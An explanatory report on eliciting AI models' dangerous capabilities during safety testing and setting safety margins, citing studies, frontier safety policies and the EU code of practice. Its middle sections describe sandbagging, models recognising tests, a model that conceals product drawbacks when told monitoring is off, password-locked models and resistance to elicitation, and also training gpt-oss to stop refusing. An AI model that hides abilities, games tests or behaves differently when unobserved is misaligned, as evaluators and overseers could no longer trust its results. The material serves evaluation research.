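A small change in test conditions can turn near-total failure into frequent success. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an AI agent had to build simulations under a limit of 115,000 output *tokens*, the word fragments that language models read and write. It passed 1 of 48 runs. After the researchers doubled the limit, the same model passed 32 of 62. When they raised the limit without telling the agent, it passed all four runs. The limit itself had caused the failures, rather than the agent's attempts to work within it.

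Ordinary statistics would not have revealed the problem, because they account only for chance variation between runs. The Wilson interval for 1 success in 48 runs is about 0.4 to 11 per cent, but the success rate was 52 per cent when the limit was raised.

Testers can only estimate the elicitation gap, because they do not know what someone else could get from the model. They usually estimate it by improving their methods and seeing how far the score rises. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR in which changes in elicitation mattered much more than changes of model version on some agent tasks.

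### Refusals, prompts and tools

Testers should start with a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, often called a *helpful-only* model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made one to study how dangerous OpenAI's gpt-oss could become. Anyone can download the weights of gpt-oss and retrain it, so they imagined a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing. On a set of long questions about biological threats, human experts scored about 20 per cent. The released model scored zero because its safety training made it refuse to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge. After the researchers trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it scored higher than the experts.

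Subject experts should then write the prompts, because they can see when an answer is nearly right and ask for the missing detail. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) asking the same question in several wordings, so that the result does not depend on one phrasing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried a range of prompts, including Bible verses, and found that some with no apparent connection to the task raised models' scores.

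Because prompts vary so much in how well they work, testers should try many and report the best result. A provider that did this with 20 versions of its CV tool would overstate the tool's accuracy. But a developer trying to rule out a capability is more concerned about underestimating the model, so a best-of-20 score inflated by luck would err on the safe side.

*Scaffolding* is software around a model that gives it tools, tracks its work and determines its next prompt. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of its effect. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5 per cent of one benchmark's examples of a common type of software flaw. With scaffolding from the later Project Naptime, it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts.

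The tools have to suit the task. A web browser helped gpt-oss with biology, but when Wallace and colleagues let it browse during hacking challenges, it did not try to in 74 per cent of cases and found helpful information in only 4 per cent. A tester who had tried tools only on the hacking challenges might have concluded that tools made little difference to this model.

### More time and more attempts

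The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave six models far more tokens than testers usually allow on five benchmarks (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The models could also summarise their earlier work when they ran out of room and submit new answers repeatedly. The table gives the average gain from raising the token limit.

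| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

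The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gains differed widely between models. Still, the table shows why no single correction for a low budget would work. A developer has to raise the budget on its own test and measure how the result changes.

McFadyen and colleagues judged whether a score had stopped rising by comparing the score at the full token limit with the score at half of it. If a model scores 60 per cent with 25 million tokens and 62 per cent with 50 million, it gains 2 points from the doubling. Dividing 2 by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3) gives a rate of 6.6 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. They treated a rate below 1 as nearly flat. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models they examined still had rates above 1 at 50 million tokens, so even those scores understate what the models can do.

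Newer models benefited most from the larger budgets, because they could solve harder tasks that take longer. A limit that was ample for last year's model may therefore hide much of what this year's model can do. A developer that keeps the limit fixed to make scores comparable will underestimate how much its models have improved.

The same limit can also affect current models very differently. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) took completed runs on Cybench, another set of hacking challenges, and calculated what each model would have scored if the testers had stopped it at $0.80 per task. Without that limit, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 percentage points and DeepSeek v4 Flash gained 10.3. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6, because it had solved most of its challenges for less than $0.80.

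Repeated attempts help more if the model finds out whether each one worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, being allowed to resubmit added 25.2 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether its answer was correct, and 9.3 points when they did not. A tester who wants to imitate someone writing software exploits should give that feedback, but testing without it may be closer to the situation of a novice following laboratory instructions.

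A test can also allow more attempts than a real attacker could make. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. Somebody searching public code for flaws could make that many, but an intruder in a live computer system probably could not, because the failures would reveal the attack.

### Training the model for the task

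Fine-tuning a model on related tasks shows whether a skill is within easy reach. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on public and private biology question sets, and on laboratory protocols in which another model had planted errors. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, but it still could not debug protocols as well as human experts, even though much of the training targeted that weakness.

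The hacking training helped much less. The researchers used 264 challenges, but the model improved on the professional-level ones by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, where it had to chain many steps, it solved nothing without hints. They then tried three other approaches, including training on successful runs by a stronger model, but none added more than four points.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version of the model was below the "High" threshold in both areas. That is much better evidence than a low score from the released model. Wallace and colleagues nevertheless noted that they might have fallen short because their training sets were small, their scaffolding was basic, and they had not put back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training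 data. An attacker might improve on any of these.

### Reading the failures

Somebody has to read the failed runs. In the power-electronics study, 10 of 11 failures in one configuration ended because the run reached the token limit. Wallace and colleagues read the hacking runs and found that gpt-oss often misjudged how long its tools would run, mishandled their output or gave up on a promising approach too early. They saw these as failures of general ability as an agent. A critic could reply that better scaffolding would prevent some of them.

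When a model fails every task in a test, faults in the test weaken the upper bound that the result puts on its success rate. Suppose a model fails all 300 tasks, but the testers find that a software fault would have made 120 of the runs fail whatever the model did. That leaves 180 valid runs, so the upper bound rises from about 1 per cent to about 1.65 per cent.

That correction assumes that the fault affected runs at random, but a time limit stops the longest ones, which may include some in which the model was making progress on a hard problem. Discarding those runs would leave mostly quick failures. The testers should instead rerun them without the limit.

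### Whether tests can set an upper limit

A developer could follow all these steps and still miss a better method. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that tests can establish a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one. When a model fails a test, nobody has a principled way to tell whether better elicitation, such as more training or new scaffolding, would change the result.

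They add that models can learn from what they read during a task. A model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous project could learn what it lacks while working on the project, so these narrow failures are weak evidence that it can't complete the whole.

Most inability claims, however, concern what certain people could do with a model, not everything that it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could settle this in principle, if the testers were better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an analysis from an AI safety research group, develops this into a practical argument. Let *A* be the methods that realistic attackers could find and *T* the methods that the testers tried. The testers do not need to find the best method in existence. They need only

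highest *p*(*m*) for *m* in *A* ≤ highest *p*(*m*) for *m* in *T*

where *p*(*m*) is the chance of success by method *m*. If the testers' best method leaves a person well short of significant help, then so does everything the attackers could find.

Redwood Research treats this as a comparison of labour and skill. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists likely to attempt such an attack, and is probably more skilled. This is a sensible way to judge the claim about a person with basic training, because testers with doctorates, a helpful-only model and a large computing budget have several advantages over that person.

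But other people are looking for methods too. Suppose that each of the 100 contractors has a 1 per cent chance of finding a method that works. The chance that at least one of them does is 63 per cent. If 2,000 hobbyists each have a 0.1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of them does is 86 per cent. The hobbyists may not want to hurt anybody, but once one of them publishes the method, a terrorist can use it.

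Redwood Research concedes that a red team cannot match everybody who experiments with a model, but says the team can read the same publications, so the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve. Repeating the tests works while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. The developer cannot recall an open-weight model like gpt-oss, or a stolen one, so before release it has to allow for later improvements in methods.

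The comparison also becomes harder as the attackers become stronger. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers can match a state with specialist staff and secret methods, partly because nobody outside knows how good those methods are. They also think that current tests are extremely likely to miss important threats or fall short on elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to match its elicitation to the resources of the people it is worried about, but notes that the developer gives little detail about those resources. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the testers matched the attackers.

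Barnett and Thiergart are right that no test can establish the limit of what a model could ever do. But in the weapon example, a developer needs only the narrower claim, which strong elicitation can meaningfully support. That support depends on a judgment about people, so the developer should report the testers' skills, hours, access and budget so that others can check the judgment.

### When the model itself may hold back

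A comparison between testers and attackers is not enough if the model might deliberately do worse on the test. *Sandbagging* means hiding an ability in this way. A model that did this could fail for every tester and later help a user whom it took to be real, or use the ability itself. Redwood Research sets out how a developer could argue that a test result still holds. Either the model is unlikely to be sandbagging, or the developer has trained it out. The argument about training has three premises:

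1. If the model would hold back on the test, it would also hold back on some of the tasks used for training.
2. The training gives it a worse score for holding back.
3. Where holding back lowers the score, training removes it.

To argue that sandbagging is unlikely, a developer can look for signs that the model could not plan it, or check that its scores fit those of earlier models and its own results on easier tasks. According to the analysis, models at the time were barely capable of such planning. That is no longer a safe assumption, because Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can recognise tests and imitate weaker systems. Comparisons with earlier models help less when abilities often improve in jumps, because a low score may just mean that the jump has not happened yet.

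A more direct check comes from psychologists who test for faked memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who is guessing will get about 25 right. A score of 14 or lower would occur by guessing less than one time in 100, so it suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models told to underperform. The models tended to pick answers in certain positions rather than avoid the correct ones, so checking for below-chance scores would not reliably have exposed them. A more capable model could also evade the check by deliberately getting about 25 questions right.

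The first premise is weakest when a model holds back on very few tasks. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who uses five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, that task has an even chance of being in the test half, in which case the model is never trained on it. More tasks of the same kind would help, but experts need a long time to write good ones.

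The second premise depends on the people who mark the answers or write the examples. They can recognise a correct explanation of a known laboratory technique, but they may not recognise that a model could have found a better strategy than any human would. Agents often work in unusual ways. Redwood Research notes that on one set of research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did, so training them to copy people could make them worse. Barnett and Thiergart make the same objection about new kinds of security flaw, because nobody has examples of them to train a model on. The premise is therefore more believable for known weapons than for novel ones.

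### How often models recognise tests

A model that sandbags selectively must be able to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models by showing them a mixture of 413 records from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions, and asking which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest.

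These figures show what models can do when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted. The researchers also had to assume that the models answered honestly. Nobody has tested that assumption, and a model that hid its abilities might well hide this one.

Estimates of unprompted recognition are lower and vary widely. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study of a model's internal activity that found signs of test recognition on about 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations with Claude. Roughly 9 per cent of the records from one evaluation include a statement by Claude Opus 4.7 that it might be in a test. Such statements were very rare in the experiments in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), but the paper warns that models may recognise a test without writing it down.

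Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, though the size and direction of the change differed between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another in which a model's statements that it was in a test made little difference to what it did. The same paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. That seems reasonable, since the evaluator could not tell which of these results applied to that model.

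All this evidence is about whether models recognise tests, and it mostly concerns good or bad conduct rather than hiding a skill. There is less evidence on how often models hold back without being told or trained to. *Below-Chance Blindness* cites a 2024 study in which some models held back spontaneously, and Taylor and colleagues describe that study's scenarios as crafted for the purpose.

In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) searched for a related behaviour, in which a model acts well only while it believes it can be caught. None of the 13 open-weight models they tested did this reliably, so they had to create the behaviour before they could study it. In one test, a model was instructed to secretly pursue sales, and a customer then asked it about drawbacks. When a memo said that monitoring was off, the model concealed the drawbacks in only 11 per cent of runs.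 It often chose not to because it suspected a trap. After training that made the memo believable, it concealed them in 90 per cent of runs.

The result is reassuring for the 13 models, but they do not include the most capable closed models. The sales test also shows that telling a model nobody is watching is a poor way to find out how it would behave unobserved. Haroen and colleagues caution that finding nothing with their method does not show that nothing is there.

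### Recovering a hidden ability

Researchers have tested the third premise, that training removes sandbagging, more than the others. They usually use *password-locked* models, which they train to perform badly unless the prompt contains a particular password. Because they know the password, they can measure the model's hidden ability.

Taylor and colleagues tested this in a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two that were hiding abilities and three that were harmless, and gave some of them odd behaviors as a distraction. The other team spent 160 person-hours reading outputs, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity to work out which were which. It classified only one of the five correctly, wrongly judging that all three harmless models were hiding abilities and missing one of the two that were.

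The team then had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Taylor and colleagues found that a single worked example of the right kind of task restored the full ability of both guilty models, but the team ran out of time before trying this on one of them. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training had also raised the scores of some harmless models, by 10 points in two cases, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model was guilty.

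For an inability claim, the developer needs to know how high the score can go, and why it was low matters less. One model that was hiding ability gained about 35 points from the training, although its password would have added only 13, so the training had taught it something as well as revealing what it hid. A developer that used the higher figure would overestimate what the model had been hiding, which is safer than underestimating it.

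Training the models not to refuse recovered none of their hidden capability, so a developer cannot count on removing refusals to remove sandbagging too. Training on tasks other than those in the test worked on the model that held back broadly, but not on the one that held back only on hacking. These results support Redwood Research's worry about the first premise.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) describes a way to recover hidden abilities without retraining, by adjusting a model's internal activity to resemble its activity when it was answering honestly. Across 11 password-locked models, which perform worse without a password, the method recovered between 94 and 101 per cent of the hidden ability. For example, if a model scores 90 per cent with its password and 25 per cent without it, it is hiding 65 points,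 and raising its score from 25 to 87 recovers 62 of them, or 95 per cent.

Their method needs examples of honest answers to compare with the dishonest ones, and testers may not have these for a model that hides an ability without being made to. An adjustment developed for one way of hiding did not work on another. It also failed completely on models with a different kind of lock, which disrupted their internal activity again at every step. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models trained to underperform could resist elicitation by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores of its own attempts, but that training on worked examples quickly recovered their abilities.

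Worked examples therefore look like the most dependable remedy so far, provided testers have good ones for the exact task the model sandbags. The main doubt is that researchers built all these models to underperform. Taylor and colleagues expect password locks may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals.

### How hidden ability weakens an inability claim

A small chance of sandbagging limits how much any number of failed trials can prove. Let *h* be the chance that a dangerous model would hide its ability throughout the test. If it does not hide it, suppose that it succeeds on each trial with probability *d*. The chance that a dangerous model gives a clean result in *n* trials is then

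*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *d*)ⁿ

If a safe model always gives a clean result, this is also the likelihood ratio.

If *h* is 5 per cent and *d* is 1 per cent, the ratio is about 0.10 after 300 clean trials and 0.05 after 3,000. It never falls below 0.05, because a model that hides its ability will keep failing however many trials are run. An assessor who began at even odds therefore can't get the probability of danger below about 4.8 per cent, and one who needs a ratio of 0.01 can't reach it with this kind of testing.

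Better elicitation can reduce *h*. If training on worked examples exposed nine out of ten models that were hiding an ability, *h* would fall from 5 to 0.5 per cent, and about 530 clean trials would bring the ratio down to 0.01. But nobody has established that nine out of ten is realistic. Even if the 11 models that Le and colleagues unlocked were a random sample of all models that hide abilities, 11 successes out of 11 would be consistent with any true rate above about 74 per cent. They are not, so the real uncertainty is larger.

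The 5 per cent figure is also an assumption, and an assessor might reasonably choose a much lower one for a model that shows no sign of strategic behaviour. The developer should state its figure and the evidence for it. Otherwise a long list of failed trials can look like much stronger evidence than it is.

### The elicitation duty in the European code

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models commits developers that sign it to much of this. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant text. Under Appendix 3.2, signatories must use elicitation that is "at least state-of-the-art" and minimises both the risk that testers draw out too little of a model's ability and the risk that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging. Suggested methods include more computing time, better scaffolding and tools, fine-tuning and careful prompting.

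The developer must be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. This is very close to Redwood Research's comparison of testers and attackers and has the same gap, since the appendix does not explain how to show that the developer meets this standard. The developer must also test the model with the kinds of tools and scaffolding it expects customers to use. A company that sells an agent with a browser and a code editor could not rely on tests of the model without them.

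Under Appendix 3.4, testers should have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They should also have a computing budget large enough to run long tests and repeat them, and engineering support to look for software bugs and refusals that might lower the results. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the developer has searched for suitable evaluators and found none.

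These duties concern effort, and because "minimise" does not mean "eliminate", a developer could follow the appendix faithfully and still leave a large elicitation gap. But the standard rises as methods improve, so a developer that tested every new model with the prompts and token limits of 2024 would no longer meet it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' published reports and found examples of the kind of measure the code suggests, such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and scores that allowed five attempts.

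The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In that time, four people working eight hours a day would have 640 hours for one model. The team in Taylor and colleagues' contest had 240 hours for five models. One of those models hid its hacking ability. With more time, the team could have trained it on a hacking task, and Taylor and colleagues believe the jump in its score would have revealed the hidden ability.

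## Setting a safety margin

Strong elicitation shows what the best known methods can get from a model on the day of the test, but a developer relies on the result for months afterwards. The developer therefore needs a safety margin, which means treating a model as below a threshold only if its test result is well below that threshold. Product-testing laboratories have long used such margins and can calculate how large to make them.

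### Guard bands in product testing

Suppose a law allows at most 90 milligrams of lead per kilogram of toy paint, and a laboratory's measurements scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 3 milligrams. If the laboratory passed every sample that measured under 90, paint with a true content of 91 would pass more than a third of the time. The laboratory therefore leaves a *guard band*, a gap between the legal limit and the highest result it will accept. A common choice is two standard deviations, which is 6 milligrams here. The laboratory then accepts nothing above 84, and paint with a true content of 91 passes only about one time in 100.

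JCGM 106, a guide from an international committee on measurement, sets out this calculation. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory that declares a pass or fail to document the rule it used. The guard band puts the manufacturer at a disadvantage, because legal paint with 82 milligrams will measure above 84, and so fail, about a quarter of the time. A laboratory that reduced its scatter to 1 milligram could raise the acceptance limit to 88. The provider of the CV tool also used a guard band when it required 919 correct answers in 1,000 to support a claim of 900.

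The method works for lead paint because a laboratory can measure its error on samples with known lead content, and because paint doesn't gain lead after the test. An AI developer can't measure its error this way because it doesn't know the greatest possible ability of any model. People also keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

### What the margin has to cover

A margin for a dangerous capability has to cover measurement error, the elicitation gap, methods that people invent after release, and growth in ability before the next test. Take again a proxy task on which a success rate of 60 per cent would be alarming, and a model that succeeds in 80 of 200 trials, or 40 per cent. The developer might make these allowances:

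| Source of error or change | Allowance, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Measurement error | 6 |
| Elicitation gap | 7 |
| Methods invented before the next test | 10 |
| Further training before the next test | 5 |

The rows add up to 28 points, so the model could reach 68 per cent before the next test. The developer can't treat it as below the threshold, even though it scored 20 points short. If the developer has finished training the model, it can leave out the last row, but the model could still reach 63 per cent, which is above the threshold.

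A laboratory with two independent errors of 3 and 4 milligrams would combine them into 5, not 7, because errors that can be positive or negative partly cancel. The last three allowances in the table can't cancel like this because better methods and more training nearly always raise a score, so it is safer to add them.

Only the 6 points for measurement error come from a calculation, the usual one for chance variation in 200 trials. The other three figures are guesses. If the developer halved them, the total would fall to 17 points and the model would pass, at 57 per cent.

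### Buffers in computing power and time

Anthropic tried to quantify the margin in its 2023 policy, which called for a sixfold buffer in *effective compute*, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra training computation. If a new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with six times the computation, effective compute has grown sixfold. With this buffer, the tests should give a warning while a model would still need six times its effective compute to reach the threshold.

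Growth between tests can use up most of a sixfold buffer. If a developer retests after every fourfold increase, a model that only just passes can grow by that much before its next test. That leaves a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) to cover measurement error, weak elicitation and new methods combined.

In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It wrote that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought the risk was minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need quantitative predictions later. But while a model's general skill at predicting text improves smoothly with computation, its success at a particular task can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. A tester can't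 tell from a score near zero whether the rise will take twice as much computation or 20 times as much.

The 2025 policy had no fixed buffer. It relied on informal forecasts and called for full testing after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months. Anthropic used calendar time for the second trigger because it had no metric for the effect of better fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. This is sensible when the distance to the threshold is unknown, because a developer that takes smaller steps will overshoot by less.

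The interval was three months in Anthropic's earlier policy. Anthropic extended it to six after finishing a round of tests three days late, having used the time to improve its elicitation. Rushed testers leave a larger elicitation gap, so a longer interval can reduce the part of the margin that covers this gap, but it increases the part that has to cover growth.

### Checkpoints and early warnings

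A developer that can't measure how close a model is to a threshold can test the model on easier tasks instead. In 2025, Anthropic used two-to-eight-hour software tasks as a *checkpoint* for its two thresholds on automated AI research. The lower threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Once a model passed the checkpoint, Anthropic would begin testing for the full thresholds, and it aimed to have stronger security in place, or nearly so, by then.

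The margin is the difference in difficulty between an eight-hour task and a researcher's job. It doesn't have to be expressed as a number, but the developer must be right that a dangerous model would pass the checkpoint. If passing requires success on too many kinds of task, a dangerous model may fail by chance or because its abilities are uneven. For example, a model with an independent 95 per cent chance of passing each of ten kinds of task will fail at least one about 40 per cent of the time.

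Checkpoints also become outdated as models improve. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours if the answers were checkable, compared with about an hour in March 2025. A developer's best model would probably pass the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint today.

Google DeepMind builds the safety margin into the alert level of its early-warning tests. Its first framework, from 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

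How low to set an alert depends on the pace of progress and on how long the developer needs to respond. Suppose a developer tests every six months, needs four more months to build safeguards, and is concerned about a model that can do 40-hour tasks. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow by a factor of 2^(10/3.6), or about 6.9, in those ten months. The alert should go off when a model can do tasks of just under six hours. An alert this low will also flag many models that are far from dangerous, and experts will have to assess every one.

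### How long a fourfold margin lasts

The figure of 3.6 months comes from Kinniment and colleagues, who work at METR. They measure a model's *time horizon*, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. In January METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) still gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019. If progress is steady, a margin in task length lasts for

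doubling time × log₂(margin)

A fourfold margin is two doublings, so at the November rate the next models use it up in 7.2 months.

| Margin in task length | Months it lasts if horizons double every 196 days | Months it lasts if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 4-fold | 12.9 | 7.2 |
| 6-fold | 16.6 | 9.3 |
| 10-fold | 21.4 | 12.0 |

The table shows multiples of task length, but Anthropic's buffers are multiples of effective compute, so the table does not show how long they would have lasted. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months. But *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic is now making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A fourfold increase would take 3.8 months at twice the rate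 and 2.5 months at three times the rate, so a developer that speeds up its own research has to test more often to keep the same protection.

Errors in the measured horizons can remove much of a safety margin from the start. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a model's true horizon is 2.3 times the measured one, a fourfold margin is only 1.7-fold and lasts 2.9 months instead of 7.2.

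The same multiple of task length can also mean different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model with a horizon of 6 minutes is therefore much closer to a 24-minute threshold than the fourfold gap suggests. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises more regularly with length, so a fourfold margin gives more protection to a developer worried about tasks of several days.

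Repeated attempts can succeed at tasks well beyond a model's 50 per cent horizon, so the usual 50 per cent standard also overstates the safety margin when someone can retry.

For the weapon example, the biggest problem is that the 3.6-month figure comes from another field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warned that METR's original trend came entirely from software and research tasks, and that AI abilities vary greatly between types of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. Help with a failed laboratory culture is harder to check, so it may be improving more slowly. A developer that assumed 3.6 months for biology would therefore probably be cautious.

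### Improvement in a released model

The METR trend compares successive models. It shows how soon a developer's next model might reach a threshold, which helps with scheduling tests and preparing safeguards. It doesn't show how much a model already on sale will improve, because that model's training has ended. Any further gains come from what other people do with it, such as writing better prompts, adding scaffolding, running it for longer or fine-tuning it.

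Those gains can be large. In Barnett and Thiergart's example, later scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 66 points. A developer that tested the model without that scaffolding and added a 20-point margin would have underestimated its later score by 46 points.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives a broader estimate. It reviews published techniques for improving a model after its initial training, including tool use, prompting and scaffolding, and calculates how much extra training computation would have raised scores by the same amount. Most of the techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. A sixfold buffer with only a factor of 1.5 left after growth between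 tests would have been too small to cover one ordinary technique.

Those figures may overstate the gains a developer should expect now. Researchers tend to report the benchmarks on which a technique works well. Developers also now train models to use tools and reason in steps before release, so the test score already includes some of the old gains. Gains from different techniques overlap too, so multiplying them would overstate the total. Still, the gains are large enough that a developer shouldn't assume a released model will remain only as capable as it was when tested.

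Anthropic's 2025 policy included a margin for the possibility that, in the months after testing, someone would steal a model or modify it through the company's own fine-tuning products. But the margin covered only methods available to a moderately resourced group, and the policy described the future effects as very difficult to estimate. Developers could improve these estimates by keeping old models and retesting each one every few months with the best methods then available. If a model's proxy score rose from 40 to 52 per cent over a year, for example, its developer would have at least one measured increase to use instead of a guess.

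### Why the measurements are getting harder

METR's original suite contained tasks from one second to 16 hours long. If a model can do nearly all of them, testers can tell that its horizon is long but not how long, so they can't say how much margin remains. Kinniment and colleagues therefore added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them, so testers can no longer use those people's results as a level above what models can do.

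Testing models on longer tasks is expensive because people have to do the tasks too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost a million dollars. At the November rate, if models could handle 16-hour tasks when the work began, their successors would handle 32-hour tasks less than four months later.

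Open-ended tasks have a different problem, which is that a person has to judge the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is some evidence that models still lack the judgment to replace a research team, although Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

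If experts can judge only a few answers, the allowance for measurement error has to be larger. In the example with a score of 40 per cent, 200 trials required an allowance of 6 points. With 20 trials, the same calculation gives 18 points, which leaves only 2 points of the 20-point gap for elicitation and new methods.

### The margin duty in the European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models makes a safety margin a commitment for developers that sign it. Under Measure 4.1, in the text that Future of Life Institute reproduces, a signatory has to define measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then has to include a margin when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must be "appropriate" and allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

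- changes in the sources of risk, such as improvements in capability after the assessment
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as poor elicitation or the past inaccuracy of similar assessments
- failures of safeguards, for example because people get around them

The code gives no figure for any of these. A signatory has to describe its margins in a report to the European Commission's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. It also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of its models has reached. Even if a risk is acceptable now, the signatory has to act before going ahead if it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable.

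A signatory must reassess its whole framework at least once a year and consider how it expects to develop and use models over the next 12 months. Task length grows about tenfold in a year at the rate in Kinniment and colleagues' post. A framework written for this year's models could therefore be badly out of date by its next scheduled review, although the code requires an earlier review if the signatory has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate.

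A developer might eventually use the accuracy of its past assessments to justify the size of its safety margin. Suppose it had retested 19 earlier models a year after release and recorded how far each one's score had risen. If the next model is no different in kind from the others, there is a one in 20 chance that it will improve by more than all of them did, so a margin equal to the largest past gain would have a 95 per cent chance of being large enough. This doesn't work well at present because few developers have 19 comparable models, the tests change from year to year, and a new technique may help the latest models more than it helped the old ones.

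Any fixed margin that the code set now, whether fourfold or 20 points, would be arbitrary, although it would be easy to check and would stop a developer from choosing its margin after seeing the score. Engineers do use conventional safety factors without deriving them from theory. Aircraft structures, for example, must withstand one and a half times the greatest load that designers expect in service. But decades of flights support that factor, and nobody has a comparable record of AI models that passed a test with a given margin and later turned out to be dangerous.

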